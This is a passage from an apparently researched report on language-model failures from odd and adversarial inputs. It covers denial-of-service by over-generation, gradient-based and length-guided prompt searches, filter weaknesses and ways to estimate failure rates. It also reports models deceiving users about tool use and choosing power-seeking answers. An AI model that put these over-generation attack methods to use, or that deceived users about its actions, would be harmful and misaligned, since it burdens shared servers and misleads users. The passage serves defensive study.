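The largest delays occur when memory runs out. To avoid repeating calculations, the server stores the keys and values of every earlier token in each conversation. If it has room for 200,000 tokens, it can hold 500 replies of 400 tokens. Six replies stuck in loops, at 32,000 tokens each, take up 192,000 and leave room for only 20 such replies. New requests then wait, or the server interrupts a reply and later repeats some of its work. Other users' replies can also slow down before the memory is full, because the processor has to read all the stored data for each new token.

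Even rare loops could take up much of a server's memory. Suppose one reply in 1,000 loops until it reaches a limit of 32,000 tokens, and every other reply has 400. The loops add only about 8% to the number of tokens. But a reply that is 80 times as long uses up to 80 times as much memory and stays there 80 times as long, so its total memory use over time equals that of 6,400 normal replies. On average, the loops would hold about 86% of the memory that the server uses for replies. A lower length limit sharply reduces that share, but it also cuts off long answers that users need.

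A customer who pays by the token would also pay 80 times the normal price for a looping reply, while under a fixed monthly subscription the AI company would cover the cost.

Continuous batching does not protect other requests when one input crashes the server. The requests in a batch share one engine, so if one of 16 contains an image that crashes it, the other 15 replies stop too. Unless the error record identifies the faulty request, the software has no way to exclude only that request after a restart, and retrying all 16 will crash the engine again.

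## How these inputs differ from optimized attacks

In the tests by Yu and colleagues, random prompts never sent GPT-4o into a repetition loop, but a search program found prompts that did. These results are compatible because random prompts indicate how often a model fails on inputs that nobody selected, while a search tests whether a harmful input exists and how hard it is to find.

### Worst case, average and tail

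To compare such results, researchers give each input *x* a loss *L*(*x*), a number that is higher when the outcome is worse. It could be the number of wasted tokens, or the number of emails that an agent wrongly deletes. Three quantities can then describe how badly a model fails:

worst loss = the largest *L*(*x*) for any input *x* in an allowed set *S*

average loss = the mean of *L*(*x*) over inputs drawn from *D*

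tail probability = the chance that *L*(*x*) > τ for an input drawn from *D*

The allowed set *S* might be every prompt of up to 64 tokens. The reference distribution *D* is a stated way of drawing test inputs, such as a random sample of last month's messages. The threshold τ is the level at which a loss becomes serious.

Suppose email agent A wrongly deletes one email in one of every five sessions. Agent B makes no mistakes in 999 sessions out of 1,000 but wrongly deletes 200 emails in the remaining one. An attacker can write a message that makes A delete 5,000 emails, but can't get B to delete more than 200.

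| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per session | 0.2 emails | 0.2 emails |
| Probability of losing more than 100 emails | 0 | 0.1% |
| Worst loss | 5,000 emails | 200 emails |

The average is the same for both agents, although most people would rather lose one email now and then than 200 at once. The tail probability includes B's rare disaster, but it leaves out losses below the threshold and counts a loss of 200 emails the same as a loss of 20,000. With a threshold of 300, both agents would score zero. The worst loss favours B, but it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to send the input that causes it.

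An optimized attack gives a lower bound on a model's worst-case loss, since a better search might find a worse input. Failures on innocent inputs affect the average loss and the probability of a large loss, because both depend on what people actually send.

According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), most researchers call a network robust if it correctly classifies a certain percentage of test inputs after an attacker has modified them. The attacker looks for the most harmful change to each input, but the percentage is an average over ordinary inputs. A model could therefore pass this test and still fail on a message unlike anything in the test set.

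A tail probability can also mislead if the inputs come from an attack. In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) used two search programs to find short prompts that made Microsoft's Phi-3 write far too much. Replies were at least twice as long as the model's context window for 25.2% of replies to the simpler program's prompts and 64.3% of replies to the other's. Both programs selected or learned prompts for this effect, so the percentages don't measure how often an ordinary user would get such a reply.

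### Long replies with and without a search

Over-generation allows the clearest comparison, because researchers have caused it with both optimized strings and plain requests. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, attacked the 7B chat version of Llama 2. Its replies normally averaged 128 tokens, and the longest of 50 had 178. A prompt of 64 optimized tokens raised the average to 6,019, about 47 times as long.

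The search used gradients, which measure how a small change to each token's embedding would affect the loss, and calculating them requires the model's weights. At each step, the program used the gradients to propose 512 altered prompts, tested them and kept the best. Geiping and colleagues ran 500 to 3,000 steps for the attacks in their paper, or 256,000 to about 1.5 million candidates per attack.

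An optimization program searched for a prompt that would make the model start its reply with the same short greeting 24 times, rather than directly lowering the probability of the end-of-sequence token. Once the repetition had pushed the model out of its usual chat format, the reply turned into gibberish and ran on. Some of the other optimized prompts contained glitch tokens, so a search can find the same weak points that users hit by accident.

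Plain requests for enormous outputs were less effective at overloading models when Gao, Pang and colleagues tested them in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024). Replies from the seven models tested averaged under 2,000 tokens. Newer models can write much longer replies, which makes them more useful but also easier to overload.

By 2026, attackers often didn't need an optimization search to find inputs that made a model fail. *NaturalSloth* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with prompts written by people and used several AI agents to produce more. The prompts were ordinary instructions for impractical, meaningless tasks, and they consistently caused excessive output in a wide range of open and proprietary models. Existing defences had significant limitations against them.

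*BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. It used nine kinds of plain request, such as for 1,250 riddles, an endless poem, or every step in adding the whole numbers up to a million. For each kind, every model answered 100 prompts four times, with replies capped at 5,000 tokens. For comparison, the models answered 100 prompts from a public collection of ordinary conversations.

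The plain requests lengthened replies in all nine models. Replies reached the cap most often when the request stated a huge length or called for many tokens with little content, such as writing out the numbers up to 10,000 in words. Most models gave replies of similar length when given the same prompt again, but reply lengths from Gemini and the two Llama models sometimes varied by more than 1,000 tokens.

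Feiglin and colleagues counted replies longer than 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, and they report that replies to ordinary prompts rarely passed any of these thresholds. That can't be right for GPT-5, whose replies to ordinary prompts averaged 1,933 tokens. If a share *p* of its replies exceeded 1,000 tokens and none exceeded 5,000, the average could be at most 1,000 + 4,000*p*, so *p* must be at least 23%. The provider's count may include hidden reasoning, but the provider still has to compute those tokens. A reply length that is unusual for one model can be normal for another.

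Models often refused requests to list everything in a vast category, and those refusals were usually brief. But some models refused by apologizing that the full answer would take too long, promised a short version, and then wrote several thousand tokens.

### Why a plain request may still not be innocent

The prompts in both studies took little skill, but they were not innocent. Chen and colleagues deliberately kept the malicious intent of their original prompts. Feiglin and colleagues told GPT-4o to write theirs as a member of a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

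Some people send similar requests innocently. A teacher might want 1,200 trivia questions about space. A 5,000-token reply to that request isn't over-generation, because the request calls for even more. The model is doing what the teacher asked, and the problem is the cost. By contrast, when Claude Opus 5 wrote more than 1,000 tokens in reply to three dashes, almost none of the text related to what the sender wanted. *BenchOverflow* is therefore better evidence about the cost of fulfilling large requests than about malfunctions.

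The difference affects which defence is suitable. Feiglin and colleagues added a reminder to each prompt asking for a concise reply. This shortened replies to most kinds of request, but had less effect on those that use many tokens for little content. They also tried the reminder on ordinary prompts and had an AI model judge the answers.

| Model | Mean length without and with the reminder (tokens) | Full answers without and with the reminder |
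|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933 and 1,365 | 93.2% and 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310 and 112 | 90.2% and 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 and 51 | 93.2% and 54.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 950 and 70 | 78.2% and 32.8% |

Most of the answers that were no longer complete still partly answered the question. But a company that added this reminder to every message would reduce rare, very long replies at the expense of giving many ordinary users worse answers. GPT-5's answers were no less complete, but it also shortened its replies the least.

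### Readability, fragility and filters

The table compares innocent odd inputs with the plain requests in these studies and with optimized attacks. The entries describe typical cases.

| | Innocent odd input | Plain request meant to cause excess | Optimized attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | None | A rough idea of what makes replies long | The model's weights, or feedback from many attempts |
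| Search effort | None | Little or none | Up to a million or more candidates |
| Readability | From normal text to a row of symbols | Ordinary sentences | Often gibberish |
| Dependence on one model | High for glitch tokens, low for very long inputs | Moderate | Usually high |
| Survival under small edits | Low for glitch tokens, high for very long inputs | Probably high | Usually low |
| Filters that notice it | Checks for empty fields, tiny images or excessive length | Limits on reply length | Filters for improbable text |

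Some optimized prompts consist entirely of English words, such as those from the simpler program of Manu and colleagues, which were only three to seven tokens long and did not have to make sense. Geiping and colleagues note that an attacker can also optimize a prompt against several open models and then use it on a closed one, but this takes much more computation.

The effect of plain requests on reply length transfers between models to some extent. In *BenchOverflow*, the reply lengths of the two Llama models had a correlation of about 0.7, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The correlation for the two Gemma models was only 0.23, so a prompt that produces a very long reply from one model may get a much shorter one from another, even if the same company made both.

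Wang and colleagues describe gradient-optimized prompts as fragile because they often stop working under a different configuration. Many innocent triggers are fragile too. Adding a space to "fortawesome" is enough to get the relevant answer, and Opus 5 mostly gave a short reply to two dashes but not to three. A person who gets a strange answer may therefore fix it by rewording the question, but a program that sends the same product name to a model every night won't make that change.

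Filters for improbable text usually measure perplexity, which is how surprising a language model finds a message on average. If the model gives the *n* tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A perplexity filter can easily catch optimized gibberish but miss a glitch token in an ordinary question. Text in which every token has a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, while gibberish in which every token has a probability of 0.00001 has a perplexity of 100,000. If a 20-token question contains one glitch token with a probability of one in a million, and the other 19 tokens each have a probability of 0.1, its perplexity is only about 18, so it passes. A long run of one word also passes, because each copy makes the next one easier to predict.

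The filter can also block innocent messages, because a genetic sequence or a message in a language the model has barely learned may look as improbable as an attack. Lowering the limit to catch a single glitch token would block far more of these messages.

### Do real attackers need optimization?

If attackers rarely use optimized prompts, defences against such prompts may deserve less attention than they get in research. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-known version of this argument. The paper grew out of a seminar at which people from industry observed that real attackers guess.

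Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from gradients or adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model). They also asked a security company for data from a working detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector had been uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the others, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

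Innocent odd inputs and pages unlike the training data both cause trouble because training barely covered them. An attacker can exploit this gap without knowing anything about the model.

In a 2021 contest, competitors had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit and the winner was the last, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of human effort. People who test commercial AI products for weaknesses have also found that they can break the products without computing gradients.

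Wang and colleagues estimate that plain prompts for long replies cost 100 to 500 times less than optimized ones. They describe the replies as comparable in length, but also report that some optimized prompts produced much longer ones. An attacker who uses plain prompts may therefore get shorter replies.

This argument calls for caution because the phishing pages came from cases in which the detector was uncertain. An optimized attack that worked well would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never enter the sample. Incident databases have a similar gap, because a victim may not recognize an optimized input. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove their claim.

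An attacker can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that attackers could make random changes to a file and keep whichever version works best. This is still an optimized attack, since the attacker deliberately searches for the input. Optimized attacks could therefore be common even if attackers don't compute gradients.

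The argument also depends on the kind of system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the argument for programs that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see these programs' gradients and have no ready way to query them, so changing inputs blindly is more practical than optimizing them. A chatbot, by contrast, answers anyone who writes to it, and an attacker can measure the length of every reply.

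In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used only the length of a model's replies to guide a search for prompts. Their program tried 20-token prompts, kept the ones that drew the longest replies and focused on similar prompts. They compared the search with 20 difficult open-ended questions, including versions that asked for a longer explanation. On some of the eight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2, the questions often failed to produce very long replies, while the search succeeded.

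These questions are a weak substitute for the plain requests in *BenchOverflow*, because none of them asked for long output, such as a thousand riddles. The search was also cheap, at roughly 10 to 50 cents per prompt according to a 2026 talk by Li and colleagues. An attacker can reuse a prompt many times, so a search may pay for itself even if it costs hundreds of times as much as a single plain request.

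Attackers therefore often don't need optimization, but the resources it requires no longer rule it out. The argument is strongest for hidden systems with several layers of protection. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model by itself, although in practice it is part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, and an attacker has to get past all of them.

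### Does protection against attacks help ordinary users?

A defence that worked for every possible input would protect innocent users as well. Real defences cover a narrower set. Suppose developers could prove that no input in a set *S* causes a loss above some limit *c*. If a share *q* of ordinary messages falls outside *S*, then

probability that the loss exceeds *c* ≤ *q*

If *S* covers 99.9% of messages and the model handles all of those correctly, up to one message in 1,000 could still fail. Odd but innocent inputs are especially likely to fall outside *S*, because developers tend to build it from normal messages and small changes to them. Attack tests don't prove that the model handles every input inside *S* correctly, so the real protection is weaker than the 99.9% figure suggests.

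Research on images suggests that resistance to artificial changes can be of little benefit to ordinary users. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Some conditions were artificial, such as added noise or optimized changes, while others came from natural variation between collections of photographs. Classifiers that resisted the artificial changes often did little or no better on the natural ones. Training on larger and more varied collections helped in several cases but did not close the gap.

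Image classifiers from 2020 are an imperfect guide to chatbots, and the evidence from language models is less direct. Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen3 8B on unusual token splits, but this hardly made it more robust to them, so training on artificial variations may not help even with variations of the same kind.

Some defenses against attacks could make failures on innocent inputs worse. One defense randomly changes characters in a prompt to break fragile attack strings. This in effect adds typos to every user's message, and typos lowered even GPT-5.4's accuracy in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. Testing several altered copies and combining the results can limit the loss of accuracy, but each copy requires another run of the model.

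A defense is more likely to work against both attacks and innocent inputs when it removes a cause they share. The patch by Yona and colleagues, which lets only the first position become an attention sink, should work for a word repeated by a faulty script as well as for an attacker's mixture of different tokens. A limit on reply length stops a loop whether an attack or an innocent input started it. It is not yet known whether other repairs, such as weakening part of the residual stream, work for both.

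## How often such inputs occur in ordinary use

Estimates of how common these failures are can differ a thousandfold because they measure different things. Some give the share of possible triggers, such as entries in a model's vocabulary, that the model mishandles. Others give the share of real messages that contain a trigger, or the share that end in a failure. The last of these best shows how often people encounter the problem, but it is the hardest to obtain.

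### From vocabulary to messages

Almost 12% of the vocabulary of Qwen3.8 27B consists of glitch tokens, by Tang and colleagues' broad definition. Far fewer than 12% of messages are likely to cause trouble, because most glitch tokens are strings that people rarely write. Suppose a model's vocabulary has 250,000 tokens, of which 30,000 are glitch tokens, and each glitch token appears on average once in 10 billion tokens of users' text. If each message has 100 tokens and the model mishandles half of the messages that contain a glitch token, it would mishandle about 0.015% of all messages for this reason.

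| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the vocabulary | 30,000 / 250,000 | 12% |
| Share of the tokens that users send | 30,000 / 10 billion | 0.0003% |
| Share of messages with a glitch token | 100 × 0.0003% | 0.03% |
| Share of messages that fail | 0.03% / 2 | 0.015% |

The frequency of once in 10 billion is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. If it were ten times as high, every figure below the top row would be too.

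Typing errors show the opposite pattern, since they are common but usually harmless. For any kind of trigger,

share of messages that fail = share with the trigger × share of those that fail

If a fifth of messages contain typing errors, and these errors spoil the answer to one in 50 of those messages, then typing errors spoil the answers to 0.4% of all messages. That is about 27 times the rate for glitch tokens, although a glitch token is 25 times as likely to spoil the answer when it appears.

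The rate also varies widely between users, which an average over all messages doesn't show. A Cebuano speaker might type a glitch token every day, while most English speakers might not type one for years. Direct measurements of failure in real material are rare. In one of them, Whisper invented speech in 1.4% of segments, but even those recordings came from a research collection.

### What public chat logs contain

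Researchers could use public chat logs to count how many real messages contain a trigger. WildChat is a large collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, published with the consent of users, who received free access in return. Its conversations average 2.52 exchanges, and 3.7% go beyond ten, according to *WildChat* (2024). *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of the conversations in WildChat have fewer than 1,000 tokens, as do over 90% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection of real chats.

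Some people nevertheless send very long messages. *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) describes conversations that reached the model's limit of 8,192 tokens with the first message, possibly because the user wanted a summary or an analysis of code. An average doesn't show how common such messages are. *Search Arena* (2025) gives a mean prompt length of 594.9 for WildChat and 57.1 for a collection of questions to AI search tools. If 95 prompts had a length of 100 and five had a length of 10,000, the mean would be 595, so a few pasted documents could account for most of the difference.

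Researchers sometimes remove records that would help show how often such inputs occur. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) examined about 90,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people shared their chats. It excluded 2,708 in which ChatGPT never replied, probably because of connection problems, and another 8,412 of unusual length. Some conversations had more than 700 turns. These exclusions make sense in a study of typical use, but a message that crashed the server would also appear in the log without a reply.

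There appears to be no published count of repetitive, nearly empty or garbled messages in these logs. Company reports don't provide one either. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sorts messages into 53 categories to measure how many capabilities people use, but gives no figure for odd inputs.

A short program could easily find every message in WildChat that is blank or contains only punctuation, and a tokenizer could find every message with a known glitch token. It would be harder to tell what the senders intended, because people also type nonsense to see what a chatbot will do. The logs also come from before people routinely connected agents to whole inboxes, so they probably understate how often very long inputs occur now.

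### What a clean test rules out

Even with a good sample of messages, a test may produce no failures at all. That doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. If each message has a probability *p* of causing a failure, and the messages are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this probability to 5%:

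(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The result is an upper limit with 95% confidence, and the true rate may be far lower. Applied to three clean records from earlier in this subject's history, the rule gives these limits:

| Record without a failure | *n* | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Austin's three-dash message with a one-line system prompt | 24 | About 12% |
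| Random prompts that Yu and colleagues sent to GPT-4o | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| Flight plans that the NATS software processed before its failure | 15 million | 1 in 5 million |

Despite the impressive NATS record, a failure rate at the upper limit would cause an average of three failures in another 15 million plans. Each limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test, so a test using a million copies of one message would give a limit for that message alone.

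Measuring a rare failure takes even more tests than ruling out a common one. With *n* tests, the typical error of the estimated rate, as a fraction of the rate itself, is

√((1 − *p*) / (*np*))

Estimating a failure rate of 10% with a typical relative error of about 21% takes 200 tests, while estimating a rate of one in a million with the same precision takes about 22 million. Researchers have therefore tried to use real conversations more efficiently, to extrapolate from near misses, or to steer tests towards failures while still accounting for how likely those failures are.

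### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI researchers use old conversations to predict how a new model will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. They draw recent conversations at random, keep each one up to a user's message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
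4. AI graders count each known kind, and its share of the replies becomes the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders examine real traffic to check the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour where OpenAI also had a set of deliberately difficult prompts, predictions from the simulation were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions from the difficult prompts.

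A much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did nearly as well for GPT-5.4. The simulation beat it on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but the simulation's average score was no better. The simulation did better mainly where rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, giving the better forecast in 8 of 11 such cases.

The largest prediction error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what people asked. Without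 the differences between environments, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Models can often recognize artificial tests, and another advantage of replayed conversations is that they are harder to distinguish from real ones. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

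The published rates don't cover gibberish or endless replies. OpenAI could add graders for these, but the study also left out much of the traffic in which odd inputs are likely. It excluded conversations with file attachments, and many tiny images and very long reports arrive as attachments. It also excluded traffic from the API, which other companies' programs use to call the model, so it would miss a form that sends the model a heading and an empty field.

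Simulations can also miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. They suggest stratified sampling, which deliberately draws more of the risky conversations and then corrects for the oversampling.

If a program can recognize a kind of odd input, developers can measure how often the model fails on it by testing many inputs of that kind. Suppose one message in 1,000 is blank or contains only punctuation, and the model fails on 2% of these. A random sample of 100,000 messages would include about 100 of them and produce about two failures. Testing 10,000 such messages would produce about 200 failures and give a much more precise estimate of the 2%. Multiplying that estimate by 1/1,000 gives the rate in all traffic,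 about two failures per 100,000 messages. This method doesn't work for triggers that nobody has thought to look for.

Outsiders can make rougher forecasts with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. Their forecasts differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Independent researchers could use the same approach to measure how often models give endless or empty replies.

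### Forecasting from near misses

If a model fails once in 1,000 answers to the same message, a single test of that message would almost certainly show no failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, call the probability of failure on a given message its elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a sample tends to grow in a regular way as the sample gets larger. A small test can therefore help predict the highest elicitation probability in a large deployment, even if the test itself produces no failures.

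They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

and take the ten highest scores in the test. If a message ranks in the top 1/*n* of all messages, the method assumes that

ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

where *a* and *b* come from fitting a straight line to those ten scores. Extending the line gives the score to expect at a larger *n*, and reversing the first formula turns that score back into a probability.

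In an invented example, the worst of 100 messages typically causes a failure 0.1% of the time (10⁻³), and the worst of 1,000 causes one 1% of the time (10⁻²). The tenfold larger sample multiplies the exponent by 2/3. If this trend continues, each further tenfold increase multiplies the exponent by 2/3 again.

| Messages | Exponent | Failure probability of the worst message |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3 | 0.1% |
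| 1,000 | −2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.89 | 12.9% |

In most of the experiments, another model wrote the requests, which asked for instructions on making dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, and 72% of the time across all the sample sizes they tried. Some errors were far larger, and the average error corresponds to a factor of about 50, although nearly all the probabilities involved were small.

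In another experiment, closer to innocent use, the team generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked whether any would lead the model to choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. Nobody had written these system prompts to cause harm, but the questions were artificial, and a model may act differently in a real task.

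Jones and colleagues list several limits. The ten scores depend heavily on which messages happen to be in the test, and the test may be too small to reach the part of the range where the straight line holds. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. They also always drew the test messages and the later messages from the same source, so a change in what people send could make a forecast wrong.

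The straight-line assumption is a particular concern for odd inputs. The chance of failure may vary gradually across ordinary requests, but a one-pixel image either crashes the server or doesn't. If a test of 1,000 messages contains no such image, its ten highest scores can't help predict the crash. The method should work better for repetition loops, because chance affects whether a given reply gets stuck in one.

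### RareTrap: a chain of more severe events

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) introduced RareTrap, a method that steers its tests towards longer and longer replies and estimates how likely such replies are. The searches behind optimized attacks don't provide that estimate. RareTrap needs only the model's replies, so it also works on closed models.

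For its reference distribution, RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 points in the embedding space of another model, often the small Qwen3 0.6B. It replaces each point with the nearest token and sends the resulting text to the model under test. The text is typically a jumble of symbols and word fragments from several scripts, with no clear request.

RareTrap then divides one rare event into a chain of more common ones. A reply of 20,000 tokens is also longer than 5,000 tokens, so

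P(20,000 or more) = P(5,000 or more) × P(20,000 or more, given 5,000 or more)

If both probabilities on the right are 0.1, the one on the left is 0.01. The chain can have more links, and RareTrap chooses the intermediate lengths as it goes. For GPT-5.4 at its extra-high reasoning effort, the procedure went as follows:

1. RareTrap sent 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the replies had at least 3,706 tokens, so the probability of reaching that length was about 0.1.
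2. It kept the 100 prompts behind those replies and made small random changes to the numbers that had produced them. It accepted a changed prompt only if the reply still had at least 3,706 tokens, and otherwise kept the previous one. This took 900 more calls and gave a new set of 1,000.
3. In the new set, 131 replies reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 131/1,000 = 0.0131, or 1.31%. The random changes follow a rule that preserves the original probabilities among prompts above the cut-off. An ordinary search has no such rule. In general, with *m* links of which all but the last have probability 0.1,

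estimate = 0.1ᵐ⁻¹ × (replies in the final set that reach the target) / 1,000

If at least 20 of the first 200 replies reach the target, RareTrap stops and directly reports the share that did. The table shows four of the results for replies of 20,000 tokens or more, all with prompts based on Qwen3 0.6B.

| Model | Cut-offs (tokens) | Calls | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 878, 1,719, 8,118, 20,000 | 3,700 | 0.000335 |
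| Qwen3 14B | 330, 562, 20,000 | 2,800 | 0.0039 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 3,706, 20,000 | 1,900 | 0.0131 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 20,000 | 200 | 1.0 |

With purely random prompts, getting 20 such replies from Claude would take about 60,000 calls. Eshra and colleagues give a range of 0.0039 to 1.0 for ten open models under this distribution, but their tables include a lower value, 0.00131, for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Phi-4-reasoning reached 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts.

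The two closed models are hard to compare because they ran at different effort settings and a safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts to Claude. If none of the blocked prompts could produce a long reply, Claude's rate among the rest was about 0.12%, nearly four times the published figure but still a tenth of GPT-5.4's. In almost every GPT-5.4 reply that reached the limit, hidden reasoning had used all the tokens, so the user would have received no text.

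Many models identified the prompt as unreadable. Qwen3.5 9B wrote a suitable request for clarification and labelled it final, then kept revising it until it reached the limit. Claude Opus 5 got stuck similarly when given three dashes, so unreadable and almost empty messages may cause some of the same loops.

### How far to trust the RareTrap figures

To check the method, Eshra and colleagues repeated four of the measurements with ordinary random sampling. In all four, the average RareTrap estimate fell within the margin of error. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks covered, and warn that ties, such as several replies of the same length, could bias the estimates.

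Another of their results suggests that the estimates are noisy. For Qwen3 14B, the estimated probability of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens was 0.0039, but for at least 32,768 tokens it was 0.0076. These can't both be right for the same distribution of prompts, because every reply of at least 32,768 tokens also has at least 20,000. A twofold difference between two models therefore means little, unlike the gap between Claude and Phi-4-reasoning.

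The choice of prompts matters much more. Eshra and colleagues report that changing the model that supplied the embedding space moved estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, but the largest change in their tables is about 59-fold, from 0.545 to 0.0093 for Nemotron Nano 9B. Neither source of embeddings gave consistently higher estimates. Prompt length also mattered. For Qwen3 14B, the estimate fell from 0.010 with 20 token positions to 0.00086 with 80.

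The prompts are artificial, and Eshra and colleagues state that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. A corrupted file or text in the wrong encoding might look somewhat similar, but nobody has measured how often people send such text or whether models respond to it the same way. If one message in 100,000 were like a RareTrap prompt, GPT-5.4's 1.31% failure rate would mean about 1.3 failures per 10 million messages. RareTrap is best used to compare models on the same prompts or to test whether a fix has made long replies rarer.

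### One failure per million messages

A very low failure rate can still produce many failures in a large service. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages per day, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. At one failure per million messages,

2,500,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 2,500 failures per day

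or about one every 35 seconds.

The number is probably higher now. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users when that count was made, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) reports 1.2 billion active users. If both figures count users in the same way and each person sends as many messages as before, users now send about 4.3 billion messages per day, and about 4,300 of them lead to failures. Each person may also be sending more, since OpenAI found that users sent 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than at the start.

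At the same rate, a person who sends ten messages a day has about a 0.4% chance of encountering such a failure in a year, if failures occur at random. Someone whose work involves a particular trigger would encounter failures far more often.

To show before release that a failure rate is below one per million, a developer would need to test about 3 million realistic messages without a failure. ChatGPT received that many messages in under two minutes in 2025. Real traffic can therefore reveal rare failures quickly if the company can recognize them, and a crash or an endless reply is much easier to recognize than a wrong answer that reads well.

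## Threat models and defences for failures without an attacker

When an innocent input crashes a server, the company that runs it can treat the crash as a security problem or as an ordinary software fault. The label affects who deals with the crash and how soon. Developers disagreed over which label to use when Ding and colleagues reported the control-token crashes.

### Does security require an attacker?

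Many security engineers think the presence of an attacker matters. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguishes reliable programs, which work despite random errors and mistakes, from secure ones, which work even though an intelligent adversary keeps trying to make them fail at the worst possible time. He associates reliability with "Murphy's computer" and security with "Satan's computer", a phrase from a paper by Anderson and Roger Needham.

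Suppose a certain message crashes a server that takes two minutes to restart. If one user a day sends it by accident, the server is down for 0.14% of the day. An attacker who sends it again after every restart can keep the server down all day with 720 messages. Backups and double checks also work better against accidents than against attacks. If two independent filters each miss 1% of bad inputs, both will miss about one in 10,000, but an attacker will look for an input that both miss. eWEEK similarly argued that processors and programming tools that reduce errors don't make a computer secure, because attacks are directed and not random. A team that calls every accident a security failure may therefore test its server only against accidents and wrongly conclude that it is safe from attack.

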